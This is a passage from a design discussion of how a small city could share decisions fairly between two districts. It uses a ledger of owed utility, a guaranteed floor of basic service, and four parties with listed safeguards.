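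An auditor can check the floor from a single decision, without any record of the past, so losing the ledger doesn't weaken it. A new government could still repeal the rule. The city can divide the four ledger jobs as follows.

| Job | Who does it | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Recording losses | Operator | Public body and trustee keep copies |
| Deciding how much is due | Public body | Published formula, appeal to a court, renewal every five years |
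| Making the system pay | Operator, through a program outside the model | Treasury checks the ledger before releasing funds |
| Standing good | Trustee | Deposit equal to the debt cap, payable if the operator misses a due date or stops the system |

Groups would also have the right to sue if any of these parties failed to act.

The floor reduces what the trustee has to cover. In the earlier variant where every project includes a basic emergency service for the losing district, the winning district gets a utility of 9 and the losing district gets 1. If the districts alternate and North goes first, the debt to South after the first round is 3, compared with 4 without the emergency service. It falls to 1 after the third round and zero after the fifth, so a deposit worth 3 to South is enough. If the arrangement collapsed and North won every later round, South would still get 1 each time.

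Four parties are a lot for a small city, but some of them already exist. The council's auditor could act as the public body if the auditor is independent of the council's leaders, and a bank could hold the deposit. The design also works only if planners can separate the essentials from the disputed project. Otherwise the compromise is the only option that meets the floor, and the ledger cannot affect the decision.
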